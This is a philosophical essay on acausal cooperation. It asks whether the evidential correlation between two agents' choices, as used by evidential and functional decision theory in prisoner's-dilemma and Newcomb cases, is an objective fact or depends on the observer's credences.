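# Evidential correlation and acausal cooperation: are the correlations objective or subjective?

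## How correlated choices can support cooperation without contact

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact. Neither can send the other a message, watch what the other does or punish a broken promise. Each can rely only on her own reasoning that, if the other agent thinks much as she does, her decision to help is evidence that the other will also decide to help. Philosophers have discussed this reasoning since the late 1960s, mostly to settle whether it is sound. A less familiar question is whether this evidential link is a fact about the two agents or exists only in the beliefs of whoever assesses them.

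### The $1/$3 game

The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered it in 1950 and Albert W. Tucker named it, according to Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). In a version from Lukas Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. They play once, without contact, and each cares only about their own money.

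| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | Alice $2, Bob $2 | Alice −$1, Bob $3 |
| **Alice refuses** | Alice $3, Bob −$1 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

If Bob pays, Alice gets $3 by refusing and $2 by paying. If Bob refuses, she gets $0 by refusing and loses $1 by paying. Refusing is a dollar better either way, and the same holds for Bob, so two players who follow this argument both get nothing when they could have had $2 each. Alice and Bob play only once. If they played repeatedly, Alice might pay today so that Bob pays tomorrow, which is ordinary reciprocity and needs no special theory.

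### One's own choice as evidence

Alice does not know what Bob will do, but she has credences about it. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). She also has conditional probabilities. P(Bob pays | Alice pays) is how likely she thinks Bob is to pay, assuming that she pays, and P(Bob pays | Alice refuses) is how likely she thinks he is to pay, assuming that she refuses.

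These two numbers can differ even when the players have no contact. Suppose Alice believes that Bob approaches odd problems roughly as she does. Before she thinks the problem through, she doesn't know what her reasoning or his will conclude. If she decides to pay, she has learned something about where such reasoning tends to lead, so she now considers Bob more likely to pay.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose expected value, conditional on choosing it, is highest. The expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, and under EDT the weights are the conditional probabilities just described. What matters for Alice is therefore how far apart her two conditional probabilities lie. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, writes this gap as d(B|A), with d for "difference":

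d(B|A) = P(Bob pays | Alice pays) − P(Bob pays | Alice refuses)

The quantity d(B|A) measures how much more likely Bob is, by Alice's probabilities, to pay if she pays than if she refuses. It is called perceived influence, although Alice has no effect on Bob. It also equals how much more likely Bob is to refuse if Alice refuses than if she pays.

To derive the threshold for paying, let p be Alice's probability that Bob pays if she pays, and q her probability that he pays if she refuses.

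- If she pays, she is out $1 and receives $3 with probability p, so her expected value is 3p − 1.
- If she refuses, she spends nothing and receives $3 with probability q, so her expected value is 3q.
- Paying rather than refusing therefore changes her expected value by 3p − 1 − 3q. Since p − q is d, that is −1 + 3d.

This is positive only if d is greater than 1/3. The threshold depends only on the stakes. In a game where the giver gives up c to provide a gift worth g, the same steps give d > c/g.

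Finnveden's example uses d = 0.5. Alice might then think Bob is 75% likely to pay if she pays and 25% likely to pay if she refuses. Her expected payoff is $1.25 if she pays and $0.75 if she refuses, so under EDT she should pay. With d = 0.1, the probabilities might be 55% and 45%. Her expected payoff is then $0.65 if she pays and $1.35 if she refuses, so under EDT she should keep her dollar.

Whether Alice should pay depends on how much her expectation of Bob changes with her own decision. Her confidence that he will pay is not itself a reason to pay. Suppose she thinks Bob is 95% likely to pay if she pays and 90% likely if she refuses. She expects him to pay either way, but d is only 0.05, so her choice tells her almost nothing about his. Refusing has an expected value of $2.70, compared with $1.85 for paying.

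Under causal decision theory, the main rival of EDT, Alice never pays in this game. An agent weighs only what her act would cause, and Alice's payment cannot cause Bob's, so she must use the same probability s that he pays for both of her options. Paying is then worth 3s − 1 and refusing 3s, so paying is worse by exactly $1 at every value of s. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split to how one sets up a decision problem. Agents maximise expected utility under both theories, but evidential decision theorists require the uncertain states of the world to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal decision theorists require them to be causally independent. Bob's choice is causally independent of Alice's, but by her credences it need not be probabilistically independent. The dispute remains open, and causal decision theory has many academic defenders.

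### From two prisoners to a large universe

Much of that dispute has been about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a transparent box holding $1,000. Isaacs and Levinstein lay out the two sides in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is there, but causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in the box or it is not, and that taking both boxes gets you more in either case.

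Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner chooses whether to take $1,000, and the partner receives $1,000,000 if and only if the prisoner declines. This has the same structure as the $1/$3 game, with larger payoffs. For each prisoner, the partner's choice plays the role of Newcomb's prediction. It determines whether the prisoner gets the million, and the prisoner cannot affect it. It is also some evidence of what the prisoner does, because the partner is roughly a replica of the prisoner and faces a similar choice.

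The replica can be very rough. Lewis averaged two conditional degrees of belief: that the partner will match if the prisoner takes the thousand, and that the partner will match if the prisoner declines it. If r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, declining has the higher expected value when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2. For a thousand against a million, that threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. In the notation of the $1/$3 game, the average equals (1 + d)/2, so Lewis's condition is equivalent to d > r, the same threshold as before. With a dollar against three dollars, r is 1/3 and Alice needs an average above two thirds, which is a lot of confidence to have in a stranger matching her choice. Lewis specified that the replica's reliability is reliability "as estimated by the agent". He would himself have taken the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were,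 since a prisoner who takes it is $1,000 better off than he would have been otherwise.

Douglas Hofstadter drew the opposite conclusion in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983), where the players are linked by their shared rationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) retells a simplified version of the experiment behind that column. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Answering C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and answering D adds $5 to one's own. If all twenty answer D, each gets $5; if all answer C, each gets $38. Hofstadter argued for C on the grounds that the participants are not really choosing, just as schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choose the answer, and all who do so correctly get the same result. If there is a rational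 answer to the letter, every rational participant will reach it, and each can see that this shared answer should be C. He called this superrationality.

When Hofstadter tried the problem on his friends, most of the early answers were to defect, to his dismay. Martin Gardner defected with regret, and another friend flipped a coin. Hofstadter was inclined to see this as a failure of his friends, but it also counts against the premise that able people who think hard about such a problem will reach the same answer. Oesterheld prefers to base the case for cooperation on similarity between the ways agents decide, which comes in degrees and doesn't require an authority to certify that everyone is rational. Lewis had already noted that two prisoners might be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality, and under EDT that similarity would support cooperation just as well.

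Oesterheld thinks the argument seldom has much force between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He gives the example of a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting how people answer Hofstadter's letters. As you hand in your C, the postal worker tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will answer D. Your own answer now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so the evidential case for C collapses. In terms of the $1/$3 game, d has dropped towards zero, although the other players are just as similar to you as before.

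A very large universe would contain a great many agents whom one could never observe. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that agents in such a universe should benefit the values of distant agents whose decisions correlate with theirs. Oesterheld's 2017 paper introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality. In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering is left. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a flourishing society with art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, someone who cares about art and interesting things lives in a world already full of them, where many beings still suffer and where she could easily relieve that suffering. Neither will ever learn that the other exists. But if they reason alike, a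 decision by the first to help where she can easily do so is evidence that the second decides likewise, and each gains far more than she gives up.

If these were the only two agents, and each could give the other 100 units by giving up 1, a perceived influence above 1/100 would be enough to make helping worthwhile. In a large universe the calculation is more complicated, because deciding to help strangers is also evidence that other agents with one's own values make the same sacrifice, which Finnveden counts as a loss. It therefore matters how strongly agents with different values correlate. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that they correlate much less than agents with the same values do.

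### Similarity and prediction

Alice's choice can also be evidence about Bob's if Bob predicts her choice and acts on his prediction. Suppose he is a good judge of character and has resolved to pay if and only if he expects Alice to pay. If he reads her correctly nine times in ten, she should think he is 90% likely to pay if she pays and 10% likely to pay if she refuses. That makes d equal to 0.8, well above the threshold, even if Bob is nothing like her.

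Prediction involves the same arithmetic as similarity but works through a different mechanism. When Bob predicts Alice, he acts on a belief that is linked to her choice, whereas if he merely resembles her, he doesn't need any particular belief about what she will do, because they both decide in a similar way. Oesterheld mostly reserves the term "acausal trade" for arrangements in which agents model each other, for instance because each can read the other's source code. He points out that the main technical difficulty is a regress that has to stop somewhere, since to predict Bob, Alice must predict what he predicts about her, which depends on what she predicts about him. Similarity avoids this regress because neither agent has to simulate the other.

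Finnveden rules out prediction by assuming that, by Alice's probabilities, nothing Bob observes before he chooses depends on what she does. The only source of correlation is the belief that the two may be following similar procedures. This is the case in which it is hardest to say what the correlation consists in, because a predictor can have a track record, whereas two similar agents who play once have none. Even a long record might not help. Oesterheld observes that if two similar agents always made the same choice, the data would show no correlation, because choices that never vary cannot vary together. He concludes that talk of correlated decisions makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed on this point. He likewise holds that EDT depends on conditional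 credences rather than observed frequencies.

The threshold of 1/3 comes from the payoffs, which anyone can read off the table, but the number to compare with it comes from somebody's credences. When Alice and Bob each estimate how strongly their own choice is evidence about the other's, Alice may arrive at 0.5 and Bob at 0.1, even though they are considering the same two people. If each acts on their own figure, Alice pays and Bob does not. This leaves open whose probabilities should decide the matter, and whether there is any fact that either of them could be wrong about.

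## What a correlation between two choices could be a fact about

Suppose Alice puts d at 0.5 and Bob puts it at 0.1. Someone who calls d subjective because of this disagreement could mean any of at least three different claims, and whether Alice or Bob could be mistaken depends on which claim is true.

### Three senses of "subjective"

A quantity is observer-relative if its value depends on what the observer knows. Suppose a dealer shuffles a deck and peeks at the top card, which is red. The probability that it is red is 1 for her and 1/2 for you. Neither of you has made a mistake, and anyone who knew what each of you had seen could work out both numbers.

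A quantity is underdetermined if two people with the same evidence can reasonably give it different values. For example, two analysts who have read the same reports might put the probability that a government falls this year at 20% and 30%, and perhaps neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

A quantity is uncheckable if no observation could show whether a value for it is right. Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head when he died. Nobody will ever find out which, but the answer does not depend on who is asking.

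A quantity can be subjective in one of these ways but not the others. The probability of a red card is observer-relative, but on most views it isn't underdetermined, and you can check it by dealing from many shuffled decks. The analysts' forecasts may be underdetermined, but you can score a long series of them against what happens. Whether Caesar had an even number of hairs is uncheckable but not observer-relative.

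Perceived influence depends on the observer by definition, since d(B|A) consists of Alice's own conditional probabilities. Finnveden constructs a case in which it changes as she learns more. Alice starts with d = 0.5 and thinks some further fact is 50% likely to hold. If she learns that it holds, her d becomes 1, and if she learns that it doesn't, her d becomes 0. Like your 1/2 for the red card, her earlier 0.5 wasn't an error. The case doesn't settle whether she could also have reasonably started with 0.2, given the evidence she had then.

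Checking d is harder than checking a card. If Alice pays, Bob's choice is a very weak test of her probability that he pays given that she pays. Nothing can then test her probability that he pays given that she refuses, because she did not refuse. This lack of a test does not by itself make d underdetermined, but it could leave agents free to settle on different values.

### A frequency among pairs of agents

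One way to make d checkable is to define it as a frequency in a population of pairs, which we can measure by counting. Alice's credence is then an estimate of d, and it can be wrong.

Biologists already use a quantity of this kind. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population when the more successful ones reproduce faster. If individuals meet at random, cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often. If like tends to meet like, one has to weight the payoffs by conditional pairing proportions, meaning how often cooperators meet cooperators and how often defectors meet cooperators. Skyrms points out that this is like the expected utility calculation in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT, with proportions in place of credences. *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1994) had argued that Jeffrey's theory is the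 correct framework for evolutionary games with correlated strategies.

The index of assortativity in Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* is an even closer match. It is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets one, which is the formula for d. With the stakes of the $1/$3 game, cooperators do better than defectors when the index is above the same threshold of 1/3. Individuals in the model follow hardwired strategies, so they need no beliefs about each other. The index is a fact about the population that anyone could establish by watching enough encounters.

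Alice has to decide which population she and Bob belong to before she can use such a fact. For example, 200 pairs of agents might play the $1/$3 game, 100 of type X and 100 of type Y. Each agent pays with probability 0.9 in a type X pair and 0.1 in a type Y pair, independently of the partner. The expected counts are as follows.

| | Both pay | Only Alice pays | Only Bob pays | Neither pays | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
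| **100 pairs of type X** | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| **100 pairs of type Y** | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| **All 200 pairs** | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.64 |

Among pairs of type X, Bob pays 90% of the time whether Alice pays (81 out of 90) or refuses (9 out of 10). Among pairs of type Y, he pays 10% of the time either way. So within each type, Alice's choice is no evidence about Bob's. When the two types are pooled, Bob pays in 82 of the 100 pairs in which Alice pays and in 18 of the 100 in which she refuses, so d = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

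Under EDT, Alice should refuse if she knows the type of her pair, because d is 0 and paying costs her a dollar. If she knows only the pooled counts, she should pay, because her expected value is 3 × 0.82 − 1 = $1.46 if she pays and 3 × 0.18 = $0.54 if she refuses.

Both can cite results. Across all 200 pairs, the Alices who pay end up with $1.46 on average, and those who refuse end up with $0.54. But within type X, payers average $1.70 and refusers $2.70, and within type Y, payers lose $0.70 on average while refusers gain $0.30. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Payers do better overall because 90 of the 100 payers are in pairs of type X, where partners are generous.

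### The reference class problem

The two Alices agree about every number in the table but disagree about which row to apply to this case, and counting more pairs would not resolve their disagreement. A reference class is a group of cases whose frequency someone applies to a single case. The reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many such groups, which can have different frequencies.

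Even the pooled figure depends on how many pairs of each type there are, although changing the mix makes no agent more or less like their partner. With 190 pairs of type X and 10 of type Y, Bob is expected to pay in 154 of the 172 pairs in which Alice pays and in 18 of the 28 in which she refuses, so d is about 0.25. That is below 1/3, so an Alice who knows only these counts should refuse.

Philosophers usually treat this as a problem, often a fatal one, for defining probability as frequency. Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations, including those on which probabilities are physical tendencies or degrees of belief. He responds by taking conditional probability as basic. Bob then has no unconditional probability of paying, only a probability given one description of the case or another. No class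 has to be the true one, and in the example both 0.64 and 0 can stand. This does not tell Alice which description to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

Alice might look for a class so uniform that no possible division of it would change the frequencies. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find such a class, or even verify that a given class qualifies, with finite data and computation. For example, the pairs in Type X look uniform, but the counts would be the same if both agents were certain to pay in 81 pairs, exactly one was in 18, and neither was in 1.

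### A physical chance

A radioactive atom has some chance of decaying in the next hour, and on the usual view this chance does not depend on what anyone knows. Many philosophers call such chances propensities, meaning tendencies of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, even if the set-up occurs only once. If d were a difference between propensities, Alice and Bob could both be wrong about it, and they would not need to choose a population to count.

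*The propensity theory* (2007), however, names two problems with propensities: the reference class problem again, and Humphreys' problem of inverse probabilities. An illness tends to produce positive tests, so the probability of a positive test given the illness can be understood as a propensity. If you also know how common the illness and positive tests are, you can calculate the probability of the illness given a positive test. But that probability can't be understood as a propensity, because a positive test has no tendency to produce the illness. The paper proposes to solve both problems by restating propensities in terms of Judea Pearl's theory of causality.

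That may well rescue propensities, but it does not help with d. Alice and Bob have no causal contact, so her payment has no tendency to produce his. If the conditional probabilities in d are causal tendencies, Bob's tendency to pay is the same whatever Alice does, and d is zero in every acausal cooperation game.

A common origin looks more promising, but it correlates the chances of the two choices only until the agents' type is settled. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and builds a pair of type X if it lands heads and a pair of type Y if it lands tails. Before the toss, the chances of the four outcomes match the pooled counts, and d is 0.64. After the toss, d is 0, because the type is settled and each agent pays or refuses independently. Alice decides after the toss, so her d is 0 by the chances at that time, even if she doesn't know how the coin landed. She could use the chances from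 before the toss, but only because she lacks the information to use the later ones. The correlation would then depend on her ignorance, even though the value 0.64 comes from the earlier chances.

Quantum physics may provide an exception. In Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen (EPR) experiments, physicists measure two separated particles and find correlated results. On some interpretations, nothing in the particles' shared past fixes those results in advance, so no knowledge of the past would remove the correlation. According to *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations* (Ahmed and Caulton 2014), three of the eight possible hypotheses about the experiment allow realistic decision problems on which EDT and causal decision theory conflict. But these correlations are between measurement results. To get an objective d for Alice and Bob this way, one would have to show that their decisions depend on linked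 particles, and nobody has a reason to think that the decisions of two strangers deliberating about a dollar do.

### Two programs whose outputs are already determined

The case against a physical correlation is clearest if Alice and Bob are deterministic computer programs. Given the description of the game, each program will output either "pay" or "refuse". Someone who knows both programs completely and can work out everything that follows from what she knows assigns probability 1 to one pair of outputs and 0 to the other three.

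Covariance is a standard measure of how far two quantities vary together. For two programs choosing whether to pay, it is the probability that both pay minus the product of their separate probabilities of paying. If each program's choice is certain, the covariance is always zero, even when the programs are identical copies. For example, if both are certain to pay, it is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and if Alice is certain to pay and Bob is certain to refuse, it is 0 − 1 × 0 = 0.

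The effect on d is slightly different. If a is the probability that Alice pays, then

covariance = d × a × (1 − a).

In the pooled population, a is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16. When a is 1, 1 − a is zero, so the covariance is zero and doesn't determine d. Finding d requires the probability that Bob pays given that Alice refuses, which is the probability that she refuses and he pays divided by the probability that she refuses. Both are zero when Alice is certain to pay, so d is undefined for the fully informed observer. In pairs of known type, both acts are possible, and d is defined and equals 0.

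A correlation reappears for an observer who knows less. If she has read the two programs but not run them, she may notice that they share most of their structure and conclude that they probably give the same output, without knowing which. She is uncertain about what follows from facts she already has, which philosophers call logical uncertainty. Another way to get a correlation is to treat the two programs as a sample from a population, such as all pairs that some developer produced by the same method, and count how often their outputs match. But then the variation comes from the developer's other pairs, and someone has to justify counting those pairs. Whether Alice and Bob run the same algorithm may be an objective matter, but the fully informed observer knows that too, and for her there is still no correlation.

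### Knowing one's own inclinations

If d depends on what Alice knows, it also depends on what she knows about herself. The "tickle defence" of EDT, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, starts from this point. In the usual example, Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, although abstaining would not protect her from cancer.

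Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) sets out the defence with two premises. The lesion leads people to smoke only through their beliefs and desires, and Susan knows her own beliefs and desires well. When she notices her craving (the "tickle"), she already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking would give her no further evidence of it, so under EDT she can smoke.

The same argument can be made about the pooled population. Suppose agents of type X usually pay because they feel a strong urge to be generous. If Alice feels the urge, she can infer that her pair is of type X. Her d drops from 0.64 to 0, and she should refuse. Alice would then seem to have acausal reasons to cooperate only if she knew too little about her own mind to infer her pair's type.

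She would have to be quite sure that her pair is of type X before she should refuse, though. If the urge makes her 90% sure, her d is still about 0.39, and she should pay. At 95% it is about 0.25, the same as in the population with 190 pairs of type X, and she should refuse. If the gains from cooperation were larger, she would have to be even more certain before refusing.

A more basic reply is that agents can resemble each other in ways that introspection does not reveal in advance. Two people with the same beliefs and desires may still differ in how they turn them into a decision. If Alice and Bob do this in similar ways, Alice can know all her urges and still get her evidence about Bob only by deciding. Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for medical cases like Susan's, but he regards the prisoners' dilemma as a realistic case in which EDT and causal decision theory disagree.

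Eells later extended the defence to an agent who notices which way she is leaning as she deliberates and takes each new leaning into account. As Alice becomes certain that she will pay, the covariance falls towards zero, as it does for the programs, but d need not fall. If she is 99% sure that she will pay and d is still 0.64, the covariance is only about 0.006, yet paying remains the better option. Whether d also falls depends on whether her leaning already gives her all the evidence about Bob that her final choice would.

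### A rational credence

The most natural reading of d is as a credence, because a credence can take account of frequencies, chances and introspection without being identical to any of them. This reading also fits the definition of EDT, but it leaves open how much freedom Alice has in choosing her credence. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that interpreting probabilities as credences instead of propensities does not remove the difficulty with single cases, because we still have to know which objective considerations ought to constrain those credences.

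De Canson, in a thesis on beliefs about the unobserved, considers the appeal of radical subjective Bayesianism, which holds that agents ought to be logically omniscient and that there is no further norm of rationality. On this view, Alice could have any d between −1 and 1, as long as her probabilities are consistent with one another. The omniscience requirement is awkward here, because a logically omniscient Alice who knew both programs would know both outputs, and there would be no correlation left for her to have an opinion about.

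An objective Bayesian holds that evidence fixes the rational credence. On this view, Alice's 0.5 and Bob's 0.1 may both be right if their evidence differs, as you and the dealer were about the card, but if they have the same evidence about the same pair of choices, at least one of them has made a mistake. In the pooled example, an objective Bayesian could say that 0.64 is correct for an agent who knows only the pooled counts and 0 is correct for an agent who knows the type. So d depends on the observer's evidence, which fixes its value, and a third party who knew Alice's evidence could correct her judgement as well as her arithmetic. The view also implies that rational agents share a common prior, since they would all have the same credences given the same evidence.

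An objective Bayesian needs a rule for getting from a body of evidence to a joint distribution, which gives a probability for each combination of the two agents' choices. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Suppose Alice knows only that Bob faces the same game. She might give each of the four combinations of choices a probability of 1/4. Then d is zero, and she refuses. But she might instead give equal probabilities to the hypothesis that she and Bob follow the same procedure, so that their choices always match, and the hypothesis that their procedures are unrelated. If she also considers paying and refusing equally likely on either hypothesis, Bob is 75% likely to pay if she pays and 25% likely to pay if she refuses. Then d is 0.5, and she pays. Both calculations apply the same principle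 to the same evidence and differ only in how she divides up the possibilities, which is another form of the reference class problem.

The second division may seem more sensible, because it gives weight to the possibility that Alice and Bob think alike. Finnveden allows only correlations that rest on a belief in similar procedures, and warns that his results would probably not hold for priors with "unjustified correlations in them". A radical subjectivist accepts any consistent prior, so she does not distinguish justified correlations from unjustified ones. An objective Bayesian can, but she has to explain what makes a correlation justified and how strong a given similarity should make it.

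Her rule must also work for agents who have read each other's code. The code logically implies what each program will output, so a rule for ideal reasoners would return certainty, leaving no d. She therefore needs a standard for how confident someone should be about a calculation they have not finished. In the $1/$3 game, that standard would have to be precise enough for Alice to work out whether d is above or below 1/3 for two programs she only partly understands.

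## Whether running the same algorithm makes the correlation objective

Two working calculators will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this example to explain how two choices can match reliably without causal contact. If Alice and Bob decide by running the same computation, their choices match for the same reason the displays do. Shared computation looks like the strongest candidate for an objective link, because the sum does not depend on anyone's beliefs or on which population of calculators someone counts.

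### How functional decision theory uses the link

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a rival to both EDT and causal decision theory. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with an agent who plays the prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin, with the same payoffs as in Lewis's version. She reasons that her twin will reach whatever conclusion she reaches, so she cooperates, because each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. According to FDT, several implementations of one function give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons.

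Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, in which two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function. The systems need no shared history. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. A correlation alone is not enough. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

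Alice would calculate subjunctive dependence differently from d. To find d, she conditions on her act, so she counts anything that tends to go with her paying. Under FDT, she uses a model with a variable for the output of her decision function and arrows leading to everything that depends on that output. She sets the variable to "pay", recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged. Then she does the same with "refuse".

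EDT and FDT can disagree even when an act is perfectly correlated with the state of the world. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Given the letter, the probability of termites is 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses, so under EDT she pays. Under FDT she refuses, because whether she has termites does not depend on the output of her decision function.

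The two relations also differ when Alice already knows what she will do. If she is certain to pay, d is undefined, but under FDT she can still set the variable to "refuse". This may mean supposing that a computation gives an output it cannot give, a logical counterfactual with its own difficulties. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why Alice must suppose something impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, as some possible agents are. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, makes a similar proposal for the many agents who do not know which algorithm they use. But Alice would then have to judge whether Bob would also have been a different kind of agent, and unless he is a copy of her, that is the question she started with.

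Whichever supposition she uses, she needs to know where to draw the arrows between computations, and FDT does not include a way to find them. Yudkowsky and Soares take the arrows as given, and describe working them out from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

### Exact copies

The link is clearest if Alice and Bob are copies of one program. Four facts then guarantee that their outputs match:

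- Their code is the same.
- They receive the same inputs, including anything stored in memory.
- Neither uses random numbers, or both draw the same ones.
- Both machines execute the code correctly.

One can establish all four without an opinion about d. Together they imply that Alice and Bob either both pay or both refuse, and this implication holds even for an observer who already knows both outputs.

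For anyone who knows the four facts but not the output, d is exactly 1, because Bob is certain to pay if Alice pays and certain to refuse if she refuses, however likely the program is to pay. So if Alice puts d at 0.5 and Bob puts it at 0.1, neither knows that they are copies, and they may disagree about how likely it is. Suppose Alice thinks that there is a 0.4 probability that Bob is a copy, that their choices are otherwise unrelated, and that her own choice is not evidence about whether he is a copy. Her d is then 0.4, which is enough for her to pay. This 0.4 is her credence in something that she could settle by comparing the two programs.

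Real machines make errors, so suppose Alice and Bob run the same program, but in each machine an independent fault reverses the final output one time in ten. Let r be Alice's credence that the program's correct output is "pay". The last column shows how much more likely Bob is to pay if Alice sets the program's output to "pay" than if she sets it to "refuse", which is the difference FDT uses.

| r | d without faults | d with faults | Dependence under FDT, with faults |
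|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Once there are faults, d varies with r even among people who agree about the code and the fault rate, just as it varied with Alice's confidence that her pair was of type X. If Alice is 95% sure that the program outputs "pay", her refusal is more likely to come from a fault than from the program, so it is weak evidence about what Bob will do.

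The dependence under FDT stays at 0.8, because Bob pays with probability 0.9 if the program outputs "pay" and 0.1 if it outputs "refuse". Yudkowsky and Soares treat Newcomb's problem the same way. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the agent's function outputs "one box" and 1% likely if it outputs "two boxes", so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

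This is an advantage for the objectivist, since 0.8 does not depend on anyone's guess about what the program will do. But it does require a fault rate, which has to come from a frequency or a chance. It also requires that the two machines are running the same program with occasional faults, which is harder to establish the less alike the agents are.

### From copies to relatives

Copies of a program rarely get identical inputs. One copy's message may begin "Dear Alice" and the other's "Dear Bob". If the program pays when its input contains "Alice" and refuses when it contains "Bob", the two copies will do opposite things. Shared code therefore guarantees a match only if the program treats the two inputs alike. Whether it does is a fact about the program, which someone might prove from the code.

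Yudkowsky and Soares treat the function's output on each input as a separate variable, so the arrows have to show whether one output depends on another. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT has a different output in one decision problem can hold its output in another problem fixed. If she can't, he points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. But if she always can, a copy of Alice with a slightly different input has no link to Alice.

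What an agent should do can depend on how broadly one defines the function. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under FDT he should have children. This assumes that father and son count as running the same function on the same input. They share a decision theory but presumably have different beliefs about their lives, and if those beliefs are part of the input, their choices may no longer be linked.

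The effect of changing one line of Bob's program depends on what the line does. If the change affects only the format in which the program records the time, the outputs still match and d is still 1. If it reverses the final answer, Bob pays exactly when Alice refuses and d is −1. Someone who understands the program can tell which kind of change it is, but counting the changed lines is not enough.

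Two programs can also give the same output for every input while working quite differently. One might add in columns while the other counts up one at a time. Their outputs are as certain to match as those of copies, so the correlation depends on the function they compute rather than on their code. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since their calculators may differ in design. Kocurek likewise represents decision algorithms as functions and sets aside finer distinctions between algorithms with the same inputs and outputs.

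It is harder for Alice to know that two programs are equivalent than to know that they are copies. No general method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. She could run both programs on the $1/$3 game, but then she would know the outputs, and her choice would give her no further evidence about them. She needs a proof of equivalence that does not reveal the output.

The programs must also be equivalent on inputs other than the game itself. A program can only pay or refuse in the game, so if only that input counted, any two programs that pay would be equivalent, even if one of them always pays. But if Alice knows that Bob's program always pays, her d is 0, because he would have paid whatever she concluded. An objectivist has to say which other inputs count.

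Finally, suppose a developer trains two different programs on the same examples, from different random starting points. In tests on similar games, each program pays half the time and their choices match 90% of the time. Going by those frequencies, d is 0.8. No logical fact makes the two outputs match, and FDT does not settle how to treat them. If Alice models Bob's program as a 90% accurate version of her own, the dependence is 0.8. If she models the programs as two functions with a common origin, setting the output of hers leaves his unchanged, and the dependence is 0. The test results support both models equally well. The twin in *Cheating Death in Damascus* runs "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

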